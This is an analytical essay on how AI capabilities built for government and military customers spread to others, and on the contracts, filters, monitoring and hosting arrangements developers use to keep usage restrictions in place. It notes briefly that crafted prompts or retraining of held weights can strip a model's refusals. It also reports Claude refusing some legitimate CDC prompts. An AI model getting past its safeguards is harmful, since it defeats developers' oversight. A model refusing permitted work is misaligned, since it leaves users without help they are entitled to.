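# How AI capabilities built for one customer spread to others

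## What it means to build an AI capability for one customer

A customer-specific AI capability is one that an AI developer builds, adapts or opens up for one buyer or one kind of buyer, such as a language model for intelligence analysts or a bug-finding model for a government's own security teams. Sales to militaries and intelligence services attract the most argument, because developers sometimes allow these buyers uses that they forbid to everyone else. A deal for a customer-specific capability usually includes a customer-specific restriction, which is a limit the developer sets for one customer or class of customers on who may use the capability, or for what. Military drones and commercial spyware also started out with a small group of government buyers, and both spread well beyond it. Whether AI capabilities spread in the same way depends a good deal on what the first buyer receives.

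### The parts that can travel separately

The term "AI capability" loosely covers model weights, the software around them, data, know-how and access to a running service. Any of these can reach a new holder without the rest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the use of robot swarms in crisis management, also includes procurement models, standards and organisational routines among the things that move between humanitarian, civilian, policing, border and military settings.

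How a capability spreads depends partly on whether passing on a part of it leaves the first holder with less. An air force that gives away a drone has one fewer, and the new owner soon needs spare parts, so limited supply and wear slow the spread of drones.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so the weights can be stolen without anything going missing.

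The surrounding software connects the model to a customer's databases and screens the model's inputs and outputs. This software is as easy to copy as the weights, although a connector for one agency's records may be useless to anyone else. The screening matters more, because a copy of the weights alone doesn't include any safety filters the developer built into this software.

Data can also be copied without loss, though secret data is worth less once a rival has it. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that data matters most, because the hardware and network designs behind AI are familiar and what a system has learned sets it apart. Developers fine-tune commercial models on military data, which means training them further for a particular job. An outsider who can only query a model can sometimes recover pieces of its training data or imitate its behaviour, and their paper, *Mind the Gap*,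 concludes that debates over publishing weights are futile. That conclusion goes too far, because fragments and imitations take work to obtain and fall short of the original, while a stolen weights file is an exact copy of the model. But the paper is right that restricting only the file leaves the data unguarded.

Know-how falls between the drone and the file. Someone can teach a colleague to use a system without losing anything, but an agency loses a specialist's work when that specialist takes a job elsewhere.

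An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to enter a device. The most valuable kind, a zero-day exploit, uses a flaw the maker has not yet fixed. Copying an exploit leaves the first holder with the same code, but every additional user raises the chance that the maker finds the flaw. Once the maker repairs it, the exploit stops working on every updated device, whereas no comparable repair disables a copied AI model.

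The last part is hosted access, which means using a model that runs on computers the developer or its cloud partner controls, so that access can be logged and cut off. The customer gets the model's answers but never holds its file. A customer can lend out a login without consequence unless the developer notices. A developer can disable a hosted model for all customers at once, which nobody can do to a file that customers have already downloaded. Anthropic moved to disable two of its models this way in June 2026, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both by 1 July and that access resumed.

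### Custom models, adjusted terms and integrators

Some developers make a separate model for the customer. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced a set of these, open only to people who work in classified environments. Compared with the ordinary Claude models, they understand certain languages and intelligence documents better and refuse less often when users bring classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can run in top secret settings. In the same month, OpenAI (2025) offered custom national security models "on a limited basis" alongside its standard ChatGPT products for government. Claude Gov's lower refusal rate probably comes from training. If so, it is a property of the weights, and anyone who obtained a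 copy of them would get it too.

In other cases, the customer gets the standard model and only the terms or filters differ. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) covered a standard model on a government platform. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on its contract with the former Department of Defense, describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, are not covered and would need a new agreement. The customer may also be a class whose members have to prove that they belong to it. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that a model called Mythos 5.2 was open to public sector security teams that had passed verification.

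A developer may also reach the customer through an integrator, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product and sells that product to the end customer. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company, announced that Palantir would offer Claude inside its own platform to American intelligence and defence agencies. An American insurer was already using Claude and Palantir's platform together, and its 78 AI agents had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes another case, from a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to direct drone swarms. One successful entry came from a team led by the software company Applied Intuition, which plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

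A developer in such a chain may have no contract with the final user. It then depends on flow-down, a contract term that a buyer must also impose on its own subcontractors or customers. A developer can also use more than one of these forms at once. By the time of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic was supplying both custom models and Claude inside Palantir's product.

### Anthropic's clause on government contracts

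Anthropic's published usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with Claude, allows the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the use restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. Anthropic must judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The clause does not provide for outside review or require the company to publish what it agrees. Its wording is the same in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) and the current *Usage Policy*.

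Anthropic outlined one early use in 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The examples are combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. They were therefore limited by customer, purpose and model. The announcement does not name any agency or reproduce any contract text.

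There is a reasonable case for tailoring usage terms to one customer. A policy for the general public has to forbid tracking people without their consent, but an intelligence service has legal authority to do some of this tracking. Without tailored terms, a developer must turn the agency away or loosen the rule for everybody. Critics doubt that such arrangements can stay separate. Khlaaf and colleagues think it may be necessary to insulate military systems completely from commercial models. The Pentagon has objected to developers' limits on lawful military work, which led to its open dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

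The exception allows the selected agencies to do things that everyone else may not. Others can gain the same permission without anyone passing anything on, because the developer can rewrite the general rule. The 2024 policy banned every official law enforcement application except back-office work and the search for missing persons. The current policy replaces that blanket ban with a list of forbidden purposes, including predictive policing and decisions about whom to investigate or arrest, and it permits legal research by police agencies.

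### The routes, and what it means for a restriction to hold

A route is a way a capability passes from its first customer to someone else. Government purchase terms can widen the permitted use for many agencies at once, and agencies can give surplus equipment to other bodies or buy jointly with them. A company can sell a spin-off, which is a product for new buyers developed from work done for an earlier customer. Export makes retransfer possible, in which the first recipient passes an item on to a third party. Sellers try to catch this through end-use monitoring, which means checking after a sale that the buyer still holds the item and uses it as agreed. People can also steal or leak a capability without any contract. A developer may itself release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, whatever use the licence permits. Outsiders can also use a hosted model through someone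 else's account, or use its answers for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A restriction holds if it still constrains whoever ends up with the capability, not only the party that signed the contract. This is different from whether everyone complied with the contract. If an intruder copies the weights from the servers an agency uses, the restriction has failed, even if the agency kept every promise in its contract. If an employee lends a login to a neighbouring agency, which tries something the contract forbids, and the developer blocks the request, the restriction has held despite the breach.

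Anthropic's general policy formally covers customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products that contain Claude. It has no provision on whether a tailored exception extends to the same people, and this omission matters more as the number of customers grows. About 500 federal, state and local government organisations in the United States were using Claude by October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), an announcement of discounts through the agency that negotiates federal purchases. If one agency has special terms, many others therefore use the same family of products without them. For open-weight models, even the formal coverage is limited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that only 21.2% of the top 500 models mention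 a use policy in their model cards, the documentation that accompanies a release, and that developers often have no practical way to monitor what happens after release.

### Spin-off, function creep and the boomerang

Scholars were debating how tools come to be used beyond their first purpose long before anyone sold language models to armies. Three of their ideas differ on who the next user will be, so they are worth testing against one another.

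Writers on defence research often use the idea of spin-off, which has no single founding text. The state pays for development, and companies then sell what they learned to civilian buyers. *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025) quotes Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that Cold War military spending helped create Silicon Valley. If the idea is right, commercial products should appear after the military work and contain some part of it. Much current AI has gone the other way. Palantir's insurance customer, for example, had Claude before Palantir's classified customers did. Custom models are a fairer test, because one could look for features that were first built for the agencies and later appeared in the public product. Chen and colleagues also claim that companies often sell surveillance tools to domestic police after testing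 them in military operations, but they name no such sale.

Function creep is a tool's gradual use for new purposes, and it can happen without the tool changing hands. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that transforms the system without anyone noticing and is therefore "contestable". Each step looks like more of the same, but together the steps produce a different kind of activity, which people can then dispute. In a hypothetical case under the 2024 exceptions, an agency might start by using a system for early warning of an attack and gradually come to use it to help choose targets. The prediction of creep fails if a system still does only its original job after years of use, or if officials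 openly propose and approve the new purpose, since that is an ordinary policy decision. Because contestability is part of Koops's definition, an operator and a critic can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether creep took place. A dated, public list of permitted uses at least gives them something to compare current uses with.

The boomerang thesis holds that methods a state uses abroad return home. Aimé Césaire made the argument about colonial rule and European fascism in 1950, and Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault later took it up. In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall proposed a mechanism for it. Their earlier paper, *Perfecting Tyranny*, argues that a government faces few constraints when it intervenes abroad. It can therefore experiment there with ways of controlling a population. Under certain conditions, the results come back through roughly three channels,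 people, agencies and equipment, which Coyne and Hall call human capital, organisational dynamics and physical capital. In the human-capital channel, specialists in social control can earn more by using their skills at home, according to a passage from the paper in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2014). The book's examples include two veterans of the Philippines: Ralph Van Deman, who became the "father of U.S. military intelligence" after the Philippine-American War, and August Vollmer, who did much to shape American policing.

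If a developer approves a model for foreign intelligence analysis, the thesis implies that domestic agencies of the same country will use it next, and that analysts who learned to work with it will bring it to them. It is less clear how far the thesis can be relied on. Coyne and Hall describe their cases as illustrative and "not intended to be theory testing". They chose surveillance, police militarisation, drones and torture for their contemporary relevance, and in all four something came home. Such cases can show that methods sometimes spread this way, but not how often they stay abroad. The thesis would be weakened by a series of methods that stayed abroad despite favourable conditions at home, or by evidence that a method was domestic to begin with. Stuart Schrader, who has written on counterinsurgency and American policing, raises something close to the second objection when he argues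 that racial violence inside the United States predates the heyday of its overseas empire.

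## How developers enforce a restriction on one customer

Whether a capability stays with one customer depends partly on what the developer can do after providing it. Developers rely on contract terms, checks on the customer's identity, behaviour built into the model or the filters around it, monitoring of use, and termination. These measures depend on one another. For example, a developer that can't monitor a customer will seldom have the evidence it needs to terminate the contract.

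### Contract terms and flow-down

A customer-specific restriction usually starts as a promise in a contract. To enforce it, the developer has to detect a breach, prove it, and be willing to act against what may be a large customer.

To enforce a restriction through contract law, a developer needs a contract with the party it wants to restrict, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a developer sells a contractor access to an AI system, and the contractor breaks the contract by letting a police force use it. The developer can sue the contractor for breach of contract, but not the police force. Copyright or computer misuse law might still apply to the police force.

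Flow-down is meant to close this gap by requiring each buyer to get the same promise from the next, but the requirement can be loose. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for using Claude on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, the customer must follow Anthropic's usage policy but need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own customers and end users do too. The terms also bind successors who take over the contract with Anthropic's consent, but this doesn't cover an end user who hasn't taken it over. If a third party sues Anthropic because a user broke the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic. Apart from such claims, damages are generally capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so a customer with a small account risks little in damages even if the misuse does great harm.

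Anthropic also limited the Pentagon's use of Claude through the companies whose platforms supplied it to the department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these companies agreed to a special version of the usage policy. As of January 2026, this version allowed offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, in addition to the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had allowed selected agencies since 2024. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

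### Why developers license and seldom sell

A sale ends some of the seller's legal control. Under the first-sale rule in American copyright law, the owner of a lawfully made copy can generally resell it without the copyright holder's permission. Under a similar rule in patent law, called exhaustion, a patent holder that has sold an item can't use the patent to control what later owners do with it.

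The Supreme Court applied exhaustion strictly in Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017). Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to buyers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products acquired empties, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended with the sale, even if the sale was abroad and even though the restriction was clear and the buyer had accepted it. Lexmark may still have had a contract claim against its own customers, but it had no contract with Impression Products.

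A licensor keeps more control than a seller does, because a licence only gives permission to use something. In Vernor v. Autodesk (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that a man who had bought second-hand design software had no right to resell it, because Autodesk's original customer had only licensed its copies and had no ownership to pass on. In that situation, a developer can bring a copyright infringement claim against someone who was not a party to the contract.

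Hosted access avoids the problem because the customer never receives a copy. Restrictions are harder to enforce when the customer receives the model weights. Even a customer who bought a copy outright would have no right to make more, but this assumes that copyright protects weights, which is doubtful because a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author. A lawsuit is also of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

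### Checks on who the customer is

An identity check needs good evidence of who is applying and a rule that limits the permission to that applicant. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require the company's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A platform also needs approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but a company doesn't need it just to build a model into its own application. If a police force buys that application, the police use still requires approval, but someone has to tell OpenAI who the buyer is.

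Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. The new approval rules bring back advance checks, but only for a few sensitive groups.

An identity check fails if a customer gives a false identity or a real customer lets someone else use the account. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and the use of a second account to get around a ban. Its vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which adjust safeguards for approved applicants, can fail in the same ways. Identity checks also don't show what a customer is doing.

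### Trained behaviour and filters

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests or add filters that block them. Both methods require recognising the forbidden use from the request. This is feasible when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, but much harder for mass surveillance, because a request to summarise one phone call looks the same whether the customer has ten recordings or ten million.

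A model also can't be sure who is asking, so a restriction meant for the general public can block a legitimate user. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, not a version tailored to government, according to the California district court. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

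Users can sometimes get around trained refusals with carefully worded prompts, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove them with further training. Filters are easier to adjust for one customer because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but they work only if requests pass through them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene in real time. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

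Trained behaviour is also fixed at delivery. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model the way a company patches ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before approving it. If Anthropic discovered a way around a refusal, the weakness would remain until the customer accepted the new model.

### Monitoring and termination

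To monitor a customer, a developer needs records of use, permission to read them, and staff who can understand them. In classified work, those staff need security clearances. Secrecy rules or promises of privacy can bar the developer from reading the records. A customer can also split a forbidden project into many requests that each look harmless.

OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships provide for audit logs and automated misuse detection where the risk warrants them. OpenAI also accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and relies on government oversight officials to monitor how agencies use the technology. This division of labour is defensible in a democracy, where a company has no mandate to supervise the army, but it means the developer learns of a breach only if the customer's own government finds and reports it.

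Termination works only if the customer relies on something the developer can switch off. On Vertex AI, Anthropic can require Google to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy. Ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. Neither step takes back copies, data or results the customer already has, and a customer with another supplier can switch to it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

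A supplier's ability to switch off a model would do more than any other control to make a restriction enforceable, but military customers have good reason to refuse it, because the model might stop working in the middle of an operation. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 accused Anthropic of posing this danger. The California court found no evidence that the company could disable a deployed model, but the worry would be reasonable with any supplier that could.

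### Five hosting arrangements

Where the model runs largely determines how many of these instruments a developer can use. The table shows the developer's usual position, which a particular contract can improve or worsen.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Prompts, outputs and account details, unless it has promised not to look | A single request, an account or the whole service |
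| Cloud reseller | Usage data that the cloud provider passes on | An account, through the cloud provider |
| Integrator | The integrator's traffic at best, often without the end user's identity | The integrator's access, possibly for all its customers at once |
| Classified or disconnected network | What the customer, a partner or cleared staff report | Usually nothing after delivery, unless the developer runs safeguards inside the network |
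| Weights held by the customer | Nothing directly | Only the supply of later versions |

When a customer uses a model through a cloud reseller, the developer may see how much they use it but not what for. Under the 2024 Vertex AI terms, Anthropic receives usage data such as volume, but no prompts or outputs. A sudden rise in volume might justify asking about the cause, but it can't show whether the customer is translating equipment manuals or intercepted calls.

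Developers' control over their models on classified networks varies. The California district court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role ends once it has provided Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the company can't view prompts, change the model or shut it down. AI Spectrum India reported that OpenAI kept control of the safety software in its own Pentagon deployment, including the monitoring, and that engineers with security clearances support the work.

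OpenAI says this arrangement protects better than those of rivals that relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Each company has a commercial interest in disparaging the other's arrangement, and outsiders without clearance can't check either one. On paper, though, OpenAI kept a way to intervene that Anthropic lacked.

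The closest comparison to a customer holding a model's weights is ordinary software running on the customer's own machines. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on clouds run by other companies. A developer can still refuse to supply the next model. This may give it real leverage while models are improving quickly, but the customer keeps the old model's capabilities.

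### Claude and the capture of Maduro

American special operations forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether its use was connected to the Palantir partnership, according to its article *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*.

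Accounts conflict over what Anthropic knew. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that after the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed Claude. A senior administration official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that one executive asked another whether the raid had involved Claude at all. The official took the question to imply disapproval, because people had been shot. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners outside routine technical matters. A source told Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026) that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it complied with Anthropic's policy.

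The court record is better evidence than the anonymous source of how much Anthropic could see. Anthropic had a legal motive to play down its access, since the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. But the government had a strong reason to prove the opposite and offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence. The source may have been referring to assurances from Palantir and other partners, which would have given Anthropic only second-hand knowledge. The record contains less evidence about the question to Palantir. It includes a Pentagon official's statement that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, but doesn't show whether the concern was reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

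It's not clear that anyone broke a restriction. Fortune (2026) reasoned that direct involvement in gunfire would probably violate Anthropic's ban on lethal uses. But the Pentagon's partners had agreed to looser terms than the public policy, and the Pentagon's memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted". Outsiders can't tell from the public policy alone what a customer with special terms may do.

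Anthropic had almost no way left to monitor use except asking questions, and when it did ask, the Pentagon included the episode among its reasons for designating the company a supply-chain risk. The California court ruled against that designation in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

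### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had much more technical control over Azure, its cloud service, than Anthropic had over Claude on classified networks, and it knew who its customer was. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* cites newspaper reports of a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency. Nadella allegedly promised the unit a separate area within Azure. But Microsoft told The Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

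In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft announced that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

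On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the investigators did not open the ministry's files and looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These records showed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access under its privacy promise.

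So Microsoft could measure the storage, but it had promised not to look inside. Such a promise makes sense, because a hospital would be unlikely to put patient records on a cloud whose owner felt free to read them. But it meant the company had to rely on someone else to say what the storage was for. The first review probably failed partly because there was no allegation this precise to test.

Information may also have failed to reach Microsoft's leadership. The inquiry examined whether employees at Microsoft Israel had fully informed the leadership, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* includes a plan to look more closely at how the company manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. An employee whose clearance comes from the customer's government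 may be legally barred from telling head office what the customer is doing.

Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cited sources who said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of The Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions, so the destination remains unconfirmed. Microsoft enforced its restriction on its own services about seven weeks after the report, but this didn't affect the archive, which belonged to the customer. The company has since begun to strengthen its checks before it signs national security contracts, when it can still refuse to supply anything.

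### A restriction over several handovers

A capability can pass through many more hands than it did in either of these cases. It might go from the developer to a cloud provider, then to an integrator, a main contractor, a government agency and finally the agency's subcontractor, which makes five handovers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a restriction survives each handover with probability 0.9, and that each outcome is independent of the others. The probability that it survives all five is

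0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A restriction with a 90% chance of surviving each handover would be lost in about 40% of chains with five handovers. To have a 90% chance of surviving all five, it would need a chance of about 98% at each one. Shortening the chain also helps. With only two handovers, a restriction with a 90% chance at each would have an 81% chance of surviving both.

The handovers in a chain are probably not independent, however, because they share causes of failure. Lawyers may copy the same vague clause from one contract to the next, and secrecy rules that keep an agency from reporting misuse will probably stop its subcontractor from reporting it too. Failures then cluster in some chains, so more of the others have none. If half of all chains consist of careful parties who never drop the restriction, and in the other half it survives each handover with probability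 0.8, the average per handover is still 0.9, but the restriction survives in about 66% of chains. If all five handovers always held or failed together, it would survive in 90%. At the other extreme, if no chain had more than one failure, it would survive in 50%.

A restriction is more likely to fail when someone wants to evade it, because they can try several suppliers and use any chain that has lost the restriction. If three chains are independent and each has a 0.59 chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that all three keep it is about 0.21.

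## Government purchase terms that widen permitted use

Contract terms can remove a customer-specific restriction before anyone passes the capability on. If a government buyer insists on terms that permit more uses and the developer agrees, every office under the contract gains those uses at once, without a leak or a breach. The American government can get wider terms by acquiring rights in software and data that it pays a company to develop, or by making broad permission a condition of buying a finished product.

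### Rights that depend on who paid

Under defence procurement rules, the Pentagon's rights in custom software depend mainly on who paid for its development. Much the same is true of its rights in technical data, such as drawings and test results.

| Who paid for development | The government's rights in the software | Sharing with another agency | Sharing with another contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
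| The government alone | Unlimited | Allowed | Allowed for any purpose |
| The government and the developer | Government-purpose | Allowed | Allowed for government work, but not for commercial use |
| The developer alone | Restricted | Allowed if the first agency destroys its own copies | Allowed only for narrow tasks, such as repairing the program |

If the Army pays the full cost of a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, it can give the program to a border agency and that agency's contractor without asking the developer. If the developer paid part of the cost, the Army gets government-purpose rights. It can still share the program with both, and these rights also cover transfers to foreign governments, but the contractor can't sell the program to private customers. That limit normally ends after five years, when the Army's rights become unlimited. A developer that wants to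 keep a tool with one agency has good reason to fund the work on its own, or to negotiate special terms before it accepts public money.

The rules apply the funding test to the smallest part that the parties can practically separate. This works well for ordinary software, where one module may be privately funded and the next publicly funded, but less well for AI. If a company trains a model at its own expense and the Pentagon pays for fine-tuning, the two contributions stay distinct only if the fine-tuning is in a separate file that attaches to the original model. Fine-tuning that changes weights throughout the model leaves no obvious line between what each side paid for. It is also unsettled whether model weights count as software, data or something else.

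### Where hosted AI fits

The Pentagon generally buys commercial software under the licence that the seller offers to the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the agency's needs. The licence can include the developer's usage policy, so the policy's restrictions apply by default.

The funding categories matter even less when an agency has only hosted access to an AI model, because a right to copy or share software is of little use to an agency that never receives a copy. The agency can share its own prompts, the model's answers and perhaps tools that a contractor built around the model. But the terms of access determine whether it may use the model for surveillance.

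The Pentagon has also favoured Other Transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The usual data rights don't apply unless the parties write them in, so for commercial AI, bargaining power usually matters more than who paid for development. These agreements reduce bureaucracy, but an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals".

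### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts for AI prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts and later amendments, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. When the Pentagon negotiated follow-up deals to put the companies' models on classified networks, Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

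The special usage policy for Palantir and other partners already contained similar bans, and the Pentagon wanted such limits removed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to permit "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Anthropic's terms could forbid a lawful use, but the Pentagon's would make lawfulness the only test, and the government's own lawyers would normally be the first to apply it. An Anthropic employee's reported question about Claude's role in the Maduro raid had already added to the friction.

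At the end of February 2026, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Intercept dates the designation to March, when the formal steps followed. Governments usually worry about supply-chain risk because a hostile state might use a supplier to spy on or sabotage their systems, so it was unusual to apply the label to an American company after a disagreement over contract terms. The Miami Herald reported that the Trump administration also directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

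The military didn't immediately stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used it in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". This didn't necessarily breach Anthropic's terms, because a person may still have approved each strike. When Bloomberg asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he didn't know.

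In August, the California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation, which rests on a different law. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the result to a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, outsiders will learn less about which restrictions developers asked for and gave up.

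Because of the difference in law, Anthropic's victory in August didn't undo its defeat in September. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the litigation in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

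According to the firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to any developer, since all developers influence their models by training them. A company that builds stronger controls to make a military customer keep its promises may give the Pentagon more reason to exclude it.

Civilian agencies kept buying Claude. On 27 October the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, expanded its existing agreement with Anthropic. Agencies get 40% off usage charges, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The expansion suggests that the main problem was Anthropic's terms for military work, not a general fear that Claude was unsafe on government systems. However, the government can reasonably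 hold a military supplier to a higher standard than a supplier of office tools, since a failure in combat could kill people.

### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon soon found suppliers willing to accept its terms. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "definitely rushed". OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. On the surface, these limits include both prohibitions that Anthropic wanted.

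The contract language OpenAI published in February allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later shouldn't widen the permitted use. Even so, a limit based on existing rules adds little where those rules have gaps. Anthropic wanted its prohibitions to apply whether or not the law already contained them.

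It is unclear from the contracts The Intercept obtained how strong OpenAI's limits are. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, where they might notice misuse. But their contractual job is to help the government deploy the system, which is different from checking compliance with the agreement.

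None of the documents released for Google or xAI has a comparable oversight section. However, the government had not yet released their equivalent contracts for classified networks, so we can't conclude that these companies accepted weaker terms.

In another document, the Pentagon tried to change the model as well as the terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

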